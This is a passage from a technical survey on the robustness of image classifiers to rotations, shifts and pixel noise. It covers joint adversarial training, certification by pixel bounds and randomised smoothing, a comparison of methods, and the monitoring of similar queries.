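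An attacker can also combine rotations and shifts with added noise. Tramèr and Boneh scaled down the limits on both attacks, applied random rotations and shifts, added noise to each result and kept the most damaging one. This lowered the jointly trained model's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in a simple setting, no linear classifier does better than a trivial one against such a combined attack. It also adapts existing noise defences to the combined attack, with the best results from a version called TRADES-All.

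Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, make a stronger claim, that the two kinds of robustness can't both be high. In their artificial task, one feature is right with probability p. If accuracy under noise is at least 1 − η, their theorem limits accuracy under random transformations to

ηp / (1 − p)

This is less restrictive than it looks. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has accuracy p under both attacks, because small noise can't flip that feature and the transformations don't move it. With p = 0.9, its accuracy is 90% under both, which is exactly what the formula allows (own derivation).

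Their CIFAR-10 experiments are more informative. They used pixel noise of up to 8 brightness levels and random rotations of up to 180 degrees, rather than the worst rotation for each image.

| Training | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Pixel noise | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Both together | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
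| Rotations first, then both at rising strength | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Training on pixel noise barely changed accuracy under rotation. The trade-off appears when one model has to learn both, and it is partly due to the training method. Kamath and colleagues reduced it by gradually widening the rotations and strengthening the noise, which improved all three accuracies at once. The order of training also matters, since a model trained on noise and then only on rotations lost all its resistance to noise.

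Some later results that seem to contradict the trade-off don't show one model resisting both noise and rotation, because the experiments measure only resistance to noise. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, found that some rotation-equivariant networks resisted pixel attacks without adversarial training. A ten-layer network built entirely from equivariant layers kept 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a gradient attack with a budget of only about 2.6 brightness levels. Other equivariant designs had almost no resistance to stronger attacks. The design that did best on ordinary images did worse than a standard network on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones.

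A defender may have to balance more than two kinds of robustness. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* treats rotations and other global warps separately from local flow fields, and proposes training meant to balance robustness to both with robustness to pixel noise.

### Proofs from pixel bounds

Training and voting can make failures rare, but a grid search that finds none may have missed one between its grid points. Certification tries to prove that no transformation in a range changes the label. It works one image at a time, as *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) explains, so the usual result is the share of test images for which the proof succeeds.

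The most direct method bounds each pixel's brightness over the range of angles, then propagates those bounds through the network. Simple interval bounds treat every pixel separately, so they allow combinations that no rotation could produce. Suppose that over a range of 10 degrees, one pixel brightens steadily from 0.2 to 0.4 while another darkens steadily from 0.4 to 0.2. If a model's margin is the sum of the two minus 0.5, the true margin is 0.1 at every angle. The interval bounds allow both pixels to be 0.2 at once, which gives a margin of −0.1, so the proof fails.

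DeepG avoids much of this loss by bounding each pixel's value with linear functions of the angle. In the example, the two functions cancel and the proof succeeds. Real pixel values don't change linearly with the angle, so the bounds are still loose over a wide range of angles, and they loosen further as they pass through the network's layers.

A model can also be trained to be easier to certify. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) trains networks with a loss that rewards provable robustness as well as accuracy. It points out that earlier training methods of this kind assumed every pixel can vary by the same amount, whereas a rotation changes pixels along edges far more than pixels in flat areas. All the extra computation happens before the network is used, so it runs as fast as any other.

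### Proofs from random noise

In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to the transformation parameters, collects the resulting labels and returns the most common one. This method doesn't require analysing the network's layers and, unlike ordinary voting, comes with a guarantee.

Suppose the defender shifts an image sideways by a random amount from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and the model returns the label "dog" with probability p. An attacker who has already shifted the image by s pixels moves the centre of that distribution by s. In the worst case, every shift that gives "dog" lies on the side the attacker is moving away from. The probability of "dog" is then still at least

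Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label stays in the majority as long as this is above one half, so the certified radius is

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 3 pixels and p = 0.9, no shift of less than 3.8 pixels can change the answer (own derivation of a standard result). If the attacker can also shift vertically, the limit applies to the straight-line distance of the combined shift.

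The defender has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. If all of 100 samples return "dog", the defender can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. A thousand unanimous samples give 2.5σ, and ten thousand give 3.2σ (own calculation). The number of samples needed therefore rises quickly with the radius, and the deployed model has to process many copies of each image.

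The argument assumes that two transformations in a row equal a single combined one. This is true of whole-pixel shifts if pixels that leave one side reappear on the other, but not of rotations. Rotating by 10 degrees and then by 20 interpolates the image twice, so the result is blurrier than a single rotation by 30 degrees. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that this difference invalidates the proof. Its solution is to measure the pixel difference that the extra interpolation can cause and use an inner classifier that provably tolerates a difference of that size. Both images then get the same label, which makes the proof valid again.

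*TSS* (2020) handles interpolation by sampling many angles across the attacker's range. For each sampled image, it certifies that the label stays the same under any pixel change of size up to R. It then bounds how fast pixels change between samples, which gives an upper limit M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one. If R is greater than M, the certified regions cover every angle in the range. R comes from smoothing with noise, which is added to the pixels for rotations but can be added directly to the parameters for shifts. *GSmooth* also uses smoothing, but trains a small network to imitate the transformation.

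### How the methods compare

Wang and colleagues compared these methods with GeoRobust, their own query-based search. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images reported as robust to rotation under each method.

| Method | Up to 10° | Up to 30° | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 20.2% | 0.0% | Proof |
| Semantify-NN | 49.4% | | Proof |
| DeepG | 62.5% | 10.6% | Proof |
| DistSPT | 37% | 22% | High probability |
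| GSmooth | 65.6% | | High probability |
| TSS | 70.6% | 63.6% | High probability |
| GeoRobust | 74.8% | 66.4% | Estimate from queries |
| Grid search | 74.8% | 66.4% | None |

DeepG's result drops sharply between 10 and 30 degrees of rotation, while TSS loses only 7 points. However, the figures for earlier methods come from earlier papers, and the methods certify different networks, so part of each gap may come from the networks' resistance to rotation rather than the strength of the certification methods.

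Wang and colleagues describe GeoRobust as outperforming all the others, but a higher number means something different for each kind of guarantee. GeoRobust estimates the steepest slope from its own queries and can miss a narrow failure, so its figure may be too high. A sound proof may fail to certify images that are in fact robust, so its figure may be too low. GeoRobust's exact agreement with the grid search is good evidence that it found the failures that exist. TSS's figure is 4 points lower than GeoRobust's at 10 degrees and 3 points lower at 30. If GeoRobust queried the same smoothed classifier that TSS certifies, that small gap results from TSS's much stronger guarantee.

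TSS also takes much longer to run. For a transformation with one parameter, it took about 1,200 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 2.4 seconds for GeoRobust.

More recent proofs cover camera movements as well as flat rotations. Durand and colleagues tested standard benchmark networks on images as a moving camera would capture them. For camera rolls of up to 5 degrees, which only rotate the image in its plane, they certified 61% of MNIST cases and 69% of CIFAR-10 cases. They certified 5% and 10% for upward or downward tilts of the same size. They certified no cases for a set of traffic-sign networks, which they take as further evidence that those networks are fragile. However, 178 of the traffic-sign cases timed out, so it remains unknown whether an attack exists in those cases.

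### Watching for similar queries

A service can also defend itself by monitoring users' queries. Many pixel attacks send thousands of nearly identical images, so a stateful detector stores a compact fingerprint of each recent query and flags any account that sends too many close matches. The service can then block the account or stop returning useful answers.

Flagging users who submit many similar images works best against long searches. An attacker who tries only ten random rotations finishes before most detectors would have enough evidence. Lowering the threshold to ten images could also flag innocent users, since people often upload several versions of the same photograph. If one user in a thousand uploads ten similar images on a given day, a service with a million daily users would wrongly flag 1,000 people a day (own calculation). The fingerprint also has to match a rotated or shifted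 picture to the original, which a simple pixel comparison would not do.

Robust training makes monitoring more useful because the attacker has to search for longer. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, trying ten random rotations and shifts fools the classifier on about 78% of the images it first gets right. Training with random augmentation cuts this to about 11%. Searching the full grid still succeeds on about 35%, but finding the extra failures can take hundreds of queries about one picture (own calculations), so a detector has many more queries to examine.
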